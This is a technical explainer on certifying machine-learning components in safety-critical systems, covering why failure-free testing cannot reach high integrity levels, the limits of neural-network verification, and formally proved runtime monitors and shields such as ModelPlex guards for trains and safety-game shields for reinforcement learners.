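# Formally Verified Runtime Safety Monitors for Machine-Learning Components and Their Role in Certification

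## Why can testing alone not certify a learned component?

A runtime safety monitor watches part of a machine while it operates and overrides it when its next action could be unsafe. Engineers want to use such monitors in cars, trains, aircraft and industrial machines to guard learned components. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. When nobody can show that the network is safe enough by itself, engineers propose to prove the much simpler monitor correct and let it carry the safety claim.

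To certify a system, its developers must convince an assessor or regulator that it is acceptably safe. Functional safety standards, which cover electronic systems that people's safety depends on, set their numerical targets as rates of dangerous failure. The direct way to certify a learned component would therefore be to run it for a long time and count failures.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If a tester accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a system with a failure rate of λ or worse, a failure-free test must run long enough that e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05. This gives T ≥ ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ hours for 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the test needs about 4.6/λ hours. To show at 95% confidence that a system has no more than one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours, the tester needs 300 million failure-free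 hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/λ, and even that holds only if nobody changes the software in response.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these hours for the reliability targets of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The standard grades rigour in safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The last column of the table below converts the 95% figure into calendar time for a thousand copies running continuously.

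| Dangerous failures per hour, below | Level | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | 1,000 copies, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 34 years |

Functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, need less testing. The strictest target for them in the same work is one failure in 10⁴ demands. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which a test team can stage. A network that steers a vehicle acts continuously, so this lower requirement does not apply to it.

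In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* quantified this limit for a typical life-critical requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is over 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with ten thousand. The paper also examined a possible way around the limit, reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults that programmers have already found and repaired. For one program from an earlier experiment, the fitted trend implied that reaching the target would take 23 repairs, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take some 340,000 years.

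Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without failure. When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so supporting a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation. Any greater confidence has to come from what the observer believed beforehand. In their example, someone who wants to claim a median of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must more or less believe the claim before testing starts. That belief needs justification, and much of the case for small, provable monitors is that they might provide it.

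*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) gives the best-known figures for cars, starting from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that an autonomous fleet is no deadlier than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/λ rule in other units. If deaths do occur, estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, and showing that it is 20% lower than human drivers' rate takes 11 billion (with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover these three distances.

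Fleets are now too large for that assumption to hold. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark. That is enough driving to compare rates for common kinds of crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles.

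This is strong evidence about the service, but it does not make testing a viable route to certification. Waymo accumulated these miles on public roads after release. It calls the data retrospective validation and judges readiness through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At 25 miles per hour, the record comes to about 11 million hours, roughly a twenty-eighth of the hours required in the bottom row of the table.

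### What must hold before the hours count

All of this arithmetic assumes that the test resembles the future. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from operating logs and read off a SIL. Their conditions are severe:

- The software must be deterministic and must carry nothing over from one run to the next that could affect the result.
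- The likelihood of failure must stay constant over time.
- Someone must have detected every failure, including failures that another fault masked.
- No unnoticed factor in the environment may have influenced the record.
- The inputs in future use must follow the same distribution as the inputs in the record.

On the last point, they insist that the input distributions be identical, not just similar. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating history doesn't include that combination because nobody counts maintenance as operation. A new customer whose plant occasionally produces it will see failures that could not be predicted from the history, even though the two input distributions differ at only one point. In their example of a hidden factor, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS at all,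 but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

A neural network that processes camera images from a car on the road violates several of these conditions. Its inputs change with the season, the city and the car models on sale. Its failures are hard to count, because a crash log doesn't include cases where the network misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb.

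Running the 300 million hours in simulation raises two problems, speed and realism. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing helps only slow systems. A program that receives one input a month, and that can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, could meet their target in 16 days, while a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second gains nothing. Cheap parallel computing has since reduced the speed problem, but not the realism problem. A simulator draws its traffic and images from what its designers thought to include, so failure-free simulated hours support a claim about simulated roads, and someone still has to argue that the claim holds on real ones.

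### What learning adds

Showing by testing that conventional software meets SIL 4 would take the same 300 million hours, yet engineers certify such software. IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for the safety function but, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's share of that target. Instead, the standard recommends development methods. It also recommends probabilistic testing, though according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 7 of the standard acknowledges how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability this way. Certification therefore depends mostly on other evidence, such as a specification, a design that follows from it, reviews, structural test coverage and tight control of changes, and nearly all of this evidence is weaker for a learned component.

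Established verification checks that an implementation does what its specification requires. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that the lack of an explicit design derived from a specification undermines this approach. Developers of learned components have training data instead of a specification. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification", but a set of labelled pictures gives the correct output only for the pictures in it.

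Testers also cannot try every input. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, put the number of possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power 1,800,000, a number with more than four million digits. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test, but their testers can read the code, divide the inputs into classes that the code treats alike, and sample each class. Testers cannot divide a neural network's inputs this way. Noise too faint to see can change the label the network assigns, so a correct answer on one image guarantees little about a nearly identical one.

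Structural coverage is also much less meaningful for neural networks. For ordinary code, testers record which statements and branches the tests have executed, and an unexecuted branch indicates untested behaviour. In a standard feed-forward network, every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single image can execute every statement. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead. Bensalem and colleagues object that neurons, unlike program variables, have no clear meaning, and that such measures may be uncorrelated with the properties a tester cares about.

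Retraining also limits what testing can show, because the failure-free hours were recorded with the old weights. Established practice is to change a safety-critical system as little as possible and to document every change. Developers retrain learned components often, and a reviewer cannot read the difference between two sets of weights as a record of what changed. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that even an ordinary software fix can do unbounded harm if it is bad, and that without other evidence the only way to trust a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time. Retraining adjusts many weights at once and, as Terrosi and colleagues found, can also change how well a monitor catches the network's errors.

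The most damaging loss is that assessors of a learned component cannot start from the belief that it may have no faults. Assessors of simple critical software can sometimes argue for that belief, and a modest amount of failure-free testing can then justify considerable confidence. Bensalem and colleagues see no such prospect for machine learning, where failures are "too easy to find".

### Why not prove the network itself safe?

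A proof would make the counting unnecessary, and there are tools for proving properties of neural networks. A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs described by inequalities, and a condition on the output. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Unlike a test, a proof covers infinitely many inputs.

The difficulty is the number of cases. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once each unit is fixed in one of these two states, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers compute bounds that eliminate most of these without checking them one by one. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

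The standard example is a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, that uses 45 small networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Păsăreanu and colleagues grouped inputs with known right answers into clusters and used a verifier, Reluplex, to check whether the network gave the same advice throughout the region around each cluster. They proved 125 regions safe against any wrong advice and 52 more safe against particular wrong advice. For example, they proved that every input within a distance of 0.28 of one particular point (in normalised units, adding up the differences in all five inputs) receives "clear of conflict". They also found inputs for which the network advised a strong right turn when no turn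 was needed.

Verifiers have improved a good deal since, and an annual competition tracks them on common file formats and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2025 round, in which eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round, held in Lisbon, which again compared tools on scalability and speed. Size alone is no longer an absolute barrier, since the 2022 round already included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But Bensalem and colleagues observe that robustness verifiers are limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of input dimensions that may vary, and they doubt that the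 methods will scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons. A proof also holds for only one set of weights, so retraining voids it, though rerunning a verifier takes far less effort than repeating a road test.

Faster verifiers would not solve the harder problem of specifying what to prove. For example, "the network is correct on every image of a pedestrian" means that for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, then the network's output for x is "pedestrian". A verifier can handle the condition on the output, but the condition on the image requires a formula that decides whether any array of 1.8 million colour values shows a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and if someone did, the car could use it instead of the network.

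The statistical definition of failure has the same gap. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as the probability, in operation, of an input x on which its output differs from the true answer f(x). They show that for a classifier this equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. In practice, f(x) is whatever people say when shown the image, and people sometimes disagree. Testers can still estimate the error by asking people about a sample, but proving a theorem about all images requires a specification of f itself.

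Researchers instead prove local robustness, which means that the label stays the same for every image within a small distance of a particular photograph. This property can be stated exactly and rules out a real kind of failure, but it covers only images very close to the photograph. An image of the same pedestrian a second later, half turned and under an umbrella, differs from the original by much more than that distance. Even proofs around a million photographs would not cover nearly all of the images the camera will ever record. ACAS Xu avoids this problem only because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds, for which engineers can specify the right advice.

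Păsăreanu and colleagues concluded that, because their theorems hold only inside the proved regions, the system needs a runtime guard that detects inputs outside those regions and triggers a fail-safe action. A runtime monitor for a car or a train can avoid analysing pixels altogether by checking the proposed action against quantities such as gap, speed and braking distance, for which "safe" can be defined in one line.

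## How is a monitor's decision rule proved safe?

For a train, the safety condition can be x ≤ e, where x is the train's position and e is the end of its movement authority, the point up to which the signalling system has cleared it to run. Suppose a learned component drives the train and, at least once every T seconds, chooses between accelerating at a rate A and braking at a rate B. A monitor has to decide whether to allow each acceleration. The remaining distance must exceed the current braking distance by some margin, because the train covers ground and gains speed before the component can choose again.

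*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this train as its first example. It describes the train in differential dynamic logic, which is used to prove statements about hybrid systems, where a computer's separate decisions steer continuous motion. The description has four parts, in which v is speed, a is acceleration and v²/2B means v² divided by 2B.

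| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Init | A > 0, B > 0, T > 0 and x + v²/2B ≤ e | At the start, the train can still stop before e |
| Ctrl | (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e); a := A) | The driver may always brake, and may accelerate if the test after the question mark holds |
| Plant | t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0} | The train then moves for at most T seconds and never rolls backwards |
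| Safe | x ≤ e | The train has not passed e |

The sign ∪ means a free choice between two options, and a prime marks a rate of change. The third row models the plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical system under control. The test in the second row is the guard, the rule the monitor will enforce. Its first terms give the position after a full cycle of acceleration, and its last term gives the braking distance from the higher speed the train will then have.

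The safety claim is the formula Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)∗] Safe. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the train starts in a state satisfying Init, it will not pass e, no matter how many cycles go by or which permitted option the driver takes in each.

### Why the rule holds in every cycle

The proof uses induction because the number of cycles is unlimited. It needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. For the train, the invariant is x + v²/2B ≤ e, where the left-hand side is the point at which the train would stop if it braked from now on.

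The invariant holds at the start because Init includes it. It implies safety because v²/2B is never negative, so x cannot exceed e. The remaining step is to show that one control cycle preserves the invariant, whichever option the driver takes.

If the driver brakes for t seconds, the position becomes x + vt − Bt²/2 and the speed becomes v − Bt. The new stopping point is

x + vt − Bt²/2 + (v − Bt)²/2B.

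Expanding the square gives v²/2B − vt + Bt²/2. The terms in t cancel and leave x + v²/2B, which is the same stopping point as before braking.

If the driver accelerates for t seconds, the new stopping point is

x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B.

This grows with t because A is positive and v is not negative, so it is largest at t = T, where it equals the left-hand side of the guard. The guard allows acceleration only if that value is at most e, so the invariant holds throughout the cycle.

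Finally, the driver must always have at least one permitted option. Otherwise, the monitor could reject every command and leave the train with none to execute. Braking has no guard, so it is always available. It also serves as the fallback controller, the simple, trusted function that takes over when the monitor intervenes.

A train travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, needs 30²/2 = 450 m to stop. If it accelerated for one second, it would travel 30.25 m and reach 30.5 m/s, from which stopping takes another 465.1 m. The guard therefore permits acceleration only if at least 495.4 m remain. With 480 m left, the train could still stop with 30 m to spare, but the monitor must not let it accelerate, because a second later it would need 465.1 m and have only 449.75 m. Most of the extra 45 m is needed because the monitor decides only once a second. With ten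 decisions a second, the guard would require 454.5 m.

Simpler monitors would react too late. A monitor that checked only x ≤ e would raise no alarm about a train travelling at 30 m/s one metre before e. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that checking the invariant also detects the problem too late. When the train is travelling at 30 m/s with 449 m left, the invariant is false, but braking at B can no longer stop the train before e. The guard avoids this problem because it tests a command before the train carries it out.

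For realistic models, the algebra runs to hundreds or thousands of steps, so engineers leave the checking to a theorem prover, KeYmaera X. The user typically supplies the invariant, and the prover breaks the model into smaller pieces until only inequalities between real numbers remain, which an algorithm can decide. This last step can take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but it happens only once, offline. The computer on the train only evaluates the finished formula on current values, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

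The prover can show that a quantity never increases by showing that its rate of change is never positive. This avoids solving the equations of motion, which matters for systems whose equations have no closed-form solution. Under braking, the rate of change of x + v²/2B is v + v(−B)/B = 0, which proves the braking case.

An error in the prover could still cause it to accept a false theorem. KeYmaera X keeps the code on which soundness depends in a small core. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) verified KeYmaera X in a second prover, Isabelle/HOL, to reduce what users have to take on trust.

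### What the theorem covers

The learned driver does not appear in the formula. The sign ∪ stands for every way of choosing, so the theorem covers a well-trained network, a badly trained one, a random number generator and a driver designed to overrun e. The monitor restricts each of them to the permitted options, and the proof covers every sequence of those options. The train proof therefore still holds after the network is retrained or replaced with a much larger one, although a proof about the network itself would not.

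The theorem covers only safety, so a driver that brakes at once and never moves again satisfies it. Punctuality, comfort and energy use still depend on the network, and a train with a good monitor but a poor network is safe but useless.

The theorem is also about a model, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that such a proof covers the real machine only to the extent that the model describes it adequately. If wet rails reduce the real braking rate below B, the train may overrun even though the theorem remains true.

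### Turning the proof into checks on a real machine

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method addresses this gap. If the real system fits the model, the proof applies to it; otherwise, the proof guarantees nothing about it. Engineers cannot prove the fit in advance, because nobody has a perfect description of a real train to compare with the model. ModelPlex therefore derives formulas that test the fit during operation, one cycle at a time.

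The test checks whether at least one run of the model leads from one set of readings to the next. In differential dynamic logic, this condition is written with angle brackets, which mean "after at least one run", whereas the safety claim used square brackets, which mean "after every run". The resulting formula contains free choices and differential equations, so an on-board computer could not evaluate it quickly. ModelPlex therefore has the theorem prover try to prove it. The proof cannot be completed, because some pairs of readings do not fit the model, but the attempt reduces the formula to arithmetic conditions on the readings. These conditions become the monitor. Whenever they hold at runtime, they supply the missing part of the proof for the current cycle.

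Working this out for the train gives two checks:

- The controller monitor runs before a command reaches the motors or brakes. It accepts a = −B, and it accepts a = A if the guard holds.
- The model monitor runs a cycle later, on the new readings x⁺ and v⁺. It requires that 0 ≤ t ≤ T, that v⁺ = v + at, that x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2 and that neither speed is negative.

After one second of acceleration from 30 m/s, the speed should be 30.5 m/s. A reading of 30.8 m/s fails the check. The track may slope downhill, the motor may be stronger than specified, or the speedometer may be faulty. In each case, the proof no longer applies to this run, and the fallback controller takes over.

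A monitor that checked exact equations like these would trigger whenever a real sensor produced noise. Engineers therefore include the expected errors in the model before proving it safe. Mitsch and Platzer do this for a water tank with an inaccurate level sensor, a drifting clock and a disturbed flow. The monitor they derive accepts any reading that some disturbance within the stated limits could explain. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors show only part of the state.

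Like the original method, the 2018 extension starts from a proved model of both the controller and the plant.

A model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, when the train may already be too close to e. ModelPlex therefore adds a prediction monitor, which checks whether the current command would keep the invariant true until the next cycle, even under the worst deviation within a stated bound. If the motor might deliver 0.1 m/s² more than commanded, the train at 30 m/s would have to be 498.5 m from e, instead of 495.4 m, before it could accelerate. Without a bound, no monitor could guarantee safety, because the real motion could differ from the model by any amount between two readings.

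Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the system starts in a permitted state and every successive pair of readings passes the model monitor, the current state is safe. They also proved that a computer can derive the monitors for a broad class of models, those with solvable equations of motion and no loops inside the control cycle. They applied the method to existing models, including one of the European Train Control System, whose safety proof had taken 193 steps, and one of a ground robot avoiding collisions, whose proof had taken 3,350 steps.

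The older Simplex architecture also keeps a trusted controller ready to take over from an untrusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ModelPlex differs because its monitors are derived from the verified model with a proof that they are correct, and because they check the physical behavior as well as the control decisions.

### Letting a network learn behind the monitor

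Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good results, and on a real vehicle some of those errors would be crashes. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used ModelPlex monitors to prevent them, a method they call justified speculative control. At each step, the model monitor checks whether the last movement fitted the model. If it did, the learner may choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts. This is a shield, an enforcement mechanism that restricts a learned component to actions shown to be safe. They proved that, for any learning algorithm, every state the learner visits is safe from the first attempt onwards, as long as the model is accurate.

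The method was tested on a simulated car that follows another under adaptive cruise control, with each trained controller run from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the controller trained without monitors crashed from 10,492 of them, and the one trained with monitors crashed from none. But the monitored controller lost the car in front from 12,375 starting states and followed it properly from only 473 (against 72 for the unmonitored one), which illustrates how little a safety theorem implies about performance. The learning algorithm was deliberately basic, so these figures don't indicate how well a modern network would drive.

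When a movement does not fit the model, justified speculative control lets the learner try any action, because the list of "safe" actions came from a model that has just proved wrong. In tests where the simulator shifted the car's relative position without warning 5% of the time, the trained controller crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on how long it had trained. That is a good result, but no theorem guarantees it. For certification, ModelPlex's switch to a fixed fallback is easier to defend, because an assessor can examine the fallback in advance.

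### Guards that loosen as the system learns

A fixed guard must allow for the worst case of everything its designers did not know. If a train might meet a steep descent anywhere on its route, its guard must allow for that descent even on level track. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues replace these worst-case constants with bounds that the system tightens using its own measurements. The engineers prove the guard safe once, for all values of the bounds, and the on-board computer fills in the current values. They must also prove that tightening a bound can only make the invariant easier to satisfy, so that new measurements never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

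In the main example, the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at position x. The engineers assume only that f never exceeds a limit F and changes by at most k per metre. One of the simulated trains brakes at 4 m/s², with F = 2.5 m/s² and k = 0.002 m/s² per metre. If the shield uses only F, the guaranteed deceleration is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s takes up to 300 m. If measurements show that f is at most 0.1 m/s² at the train's current position, it can rise by at most 0.6 m/s² over the next 300 m, to 0.7 m/s². The guaranteed deceleration is then 3.3 m/s², which reduces the maximum stopping distance to 136 m.

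The engineers specify how the computer may obtain such bounds, using three kinds of inference rule:

- A direct rule sets the bound to something already known, here F.
- A BEST rule reuses an earlier bound. If f was at most c at position y, it is at most c + k|x − y| at position x, and the computer keeps the tightest bound that this gives.
- An AGGREGATE rule takes a weighted average of noisy measurements, each adjusted for distance in the same way, and adds a margin for noise.

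For each rule, the engineers prove a small theorem that does not involve probability. Probability enters through the noise margin. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the rule weights n measurements equally, the margin is zσ/√n. The factor z depends on the accepted chance ε that the bound is wrong, and is about 5.2 for ε = 10⁻⁷. With σ = 1 m/s², a single measurement needs a margin of 5.2 m/s², which is useless when F is only 2.5 m/s². Using 25 measurements reduces the margin to about 1 m/s².

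Each use of an AGGREGATE rule subtracts its ε from a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. When too little of the budget remains, the computer skips the rule and keeps its current bounds. Feng and colleagues proved that a system which starts in a permitted state, in surroundings that match the model, stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 minus the budget. A second learned policy may decide when to use the rule and how to weight the measurements, because bad decisions reduce only performance. However, it must decide without access to the measured values, and it may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Otherwise it could select readings that happened to be favourable, and the stated probability would be wrong.

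All four case studies are simulations. One train climbs the same hill repeatedly, and another runs on a new track in every episode. A robot with a lamp has to find a bridge across a river at night. An aircraft has to avoid an intruder without knowing whether the intruder follows the same rules, in a scenario based on ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The table gives averages over three training runs. The fixed shield uses the same kind of guard but never tightens its bounds.

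| Case study | Crashes in training, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, uneven tracks, precise sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train, even tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot and bridge | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft and intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

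No crashes occurred with either kind of shield, during or after training. The adaptive shield also recovered much of the performance lost with the fixed one. The difference is clearest with the robot, which never crosses the river under a fixed shield because it can't locate the bridge with enough certainty. Under an adaptive shield, it learns to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it detects the bridge. The aircraft has two independent signs that an intruder is following the rules, each with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴. Relying on one sign would exceed the budget of 10⁻⁷, so the shield permits a gentler manoeuvre only when both are present.

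The simulators obeyed the shields' assumptions by design, so the absence of crashes is evidence that the software works but doesn't show that real tracks and sensors behave like the model. When the budget was raised to 0.1 per episode, the train with the noisy sensor crashed 124 times in at least 4,000 training episodes, for which the theorem would have allowed 400 crashes or more. The probability in the theorem therefore measures a real risk, and designers have to set it with care.

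With 100-second episodes, a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode comes to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would meet only the SIL 1 target. Cutting the budget a hundredfold would bring it within the SIL 3 figure, and in the experiments this lowered scores modestly or not at all. But the budget covers only wrong inferences from noisy measurements. It excludes failed brakes and faulty computers, and it assumes that the noise model is correct. A margin of 5.2 standard deviations gives one chance in ten million only if even the sensor's rarest errors follow the Gaussian curve, and the errors of a sensor stuck at one value do not follow it.

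The shields add less than 15% to training time, even in unoptimised Python. The main burden is expert labour. The case studies produced 32 statements to prove, of which KeYmaera X proved 27 automatically or with a trivial hint. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. The hardest was the invariant for the train on unknown slopes. Someone had to devise that invariant before the prover could check it, a step that methods that compute shields by automated search try to avoid.

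## How are shields computed automatically, and what do they guarantee?

When a system has finitely many states, a computer can find the invariant automatically. The engineer supplies a model and a rule, and the computer works backwards from the states that break the rule to find the states from which breaking it can no longer be avoided.

### Which rules can a shield enforce?

A shield can enforce only safety properties, because it can use only the events so far. A run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many events, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property, and so is "once opened, the valve stays open for three seconds", which concerns a sequence of events. "The train eventually reaches the station" is not, because a late train may still arrive. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a shield can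 then enforce it only if the train has a guaranteed way to arrive on time.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes the general theory, which comes from ordinary software. An enforcer sits between a system and its surroundings, where it can suppress the system's actions or insert its own. It must be sound, meaning that the resulting behaviour always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a system alone if it already behaves well. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a permanently locked brake is sound and a monitor that never intervenes is transparent. Suppressing actions is rarely enough for vehicles, so the enforcer inserts a braking command, as the train's fallback controller does.

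### Solving a safety game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. They treat the problem as a two-player game. The system chooses the actions, and the environment chooses everything else, which is assumed to be the worst case the model allows. The system wins if the game never leaves the safe states.

Let W₀ be the set of all safe states. The computer then repeats one step:

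Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ that have at least one action whose every possible outcome lies in Wₙ.

Each round removes states or leaves the set unchanged, and since the set is finite, the rounds must end. The final set is the winning region, which contains exactly the states from which the system can stay safe forever. It is also an invariant, like the one for the train, but it is computed automatically. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

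The running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and consumers draw 0 to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In a simplified version with whole litres, the level changes by 0, +1 or +2 each second with the valve open, and by 0 or −1 with it closed. A state consists of the level (1 to 99), the valve's setting and the number of seconds the valve remains locked (0, 1 or 2), so there are 594 safe states.

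| Round | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locked open at 98 or 99 litres, locked closed at 1 litre (6 states) | The next second could overflow or empty the tank |
| 2 | Locked open for two more seconds at 96 or 97 litres, locked closed for two more at 2 litres (3 states) | The next second could lead to a state removed in round 1 |
| 3 | None | The computation ends |

The 585 remaining states determine the shield. It lets the learner open the valve only at 93 litres or below, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. It lets the learner close the valve only at 4 litres or above, because three seconds of consumption can remove 3 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues obtain the same two limits from their own 602-state version of the game.

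They prove that shields built this way are correct and interfere as little as possible. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and in which the action has some probability of leading to a violation, whatever the learner does afterwards. As with the train, both proofs apply only while the real tank fits the model. If a second pipe starts to leak into the tank, the model no longer fits, and the system wins the game by definition, even if the tank then overflows.

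The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works for an already trained network, without changing it. The shield has to stay in place after training, because a learner whose unsafe choices are always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a grid world, a simulated self-driving car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. According to Hildebrandt's slides, also titled *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the results varied. In one experiment, the shielded and unshielded learners both reached the best policy, but the shielded one did so much faster. In another, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training. In a third, the shield prevented all violations without changing the learner's performance. So a shield need not slow learning,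 although these tasks are small and simulated.

### Rules that allow some risk

The tank's shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a slippery floor, that may rule out almost everything a robot can do. Probabilistic shields instead block an action only if it is too risky. They calculate the risk using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced the idea and tried it on the game Pac-Man and on service robots, where learning took orders of magnitude fewer episodes than without a shield.

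Limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily keep the whole run within a risk limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that takes three steps. The first two steps each offer a safe option and an option that fails 10% of the time, and the last step always has a 10% chance of failure. If the limit for the whole run is 20%, one risky choice is acceptable because the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but two exceed the limit at 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. A shield that calculates only the remaining risk gets 19% at each of the first two steps and permits both risky choices. To enforce the limit while still allowing a risky choice, a shield must either record earlier choices or allow the risky option at only one particular step.

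Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield, even one with memory, can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone. For a limit of 50%, suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms is safe enough, but one that would choose it in both always dies. When the shield observes an agent about to choose the fatal action in the left room, it has no evidence of what that agent would have done in the right room. If it permits the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe agent.

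They therefore settle for shields that guarantee the risk stays within the limit and cannot permit any more policies without exceeding it. Their algorithm builds towards such a shield by adding permitted choices one at a time, from logs or between episodes, and checking the total risk after each addition. The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone with a reckless controller and a limit of 20%.

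| Shield | Probability of a bad outcome | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical, no risk allowed | 0% | 21% |
| Older probabilistic shield | 24% | 100% |
| New shield, built during operation | 16% | 54% |
| New shield, built from logs | 20% | 66% |

The older shield had no effect here. The new ones handled at least 700 queries a second, even on a model with 87,000 states, so speed is not an obstacle for models of this size.

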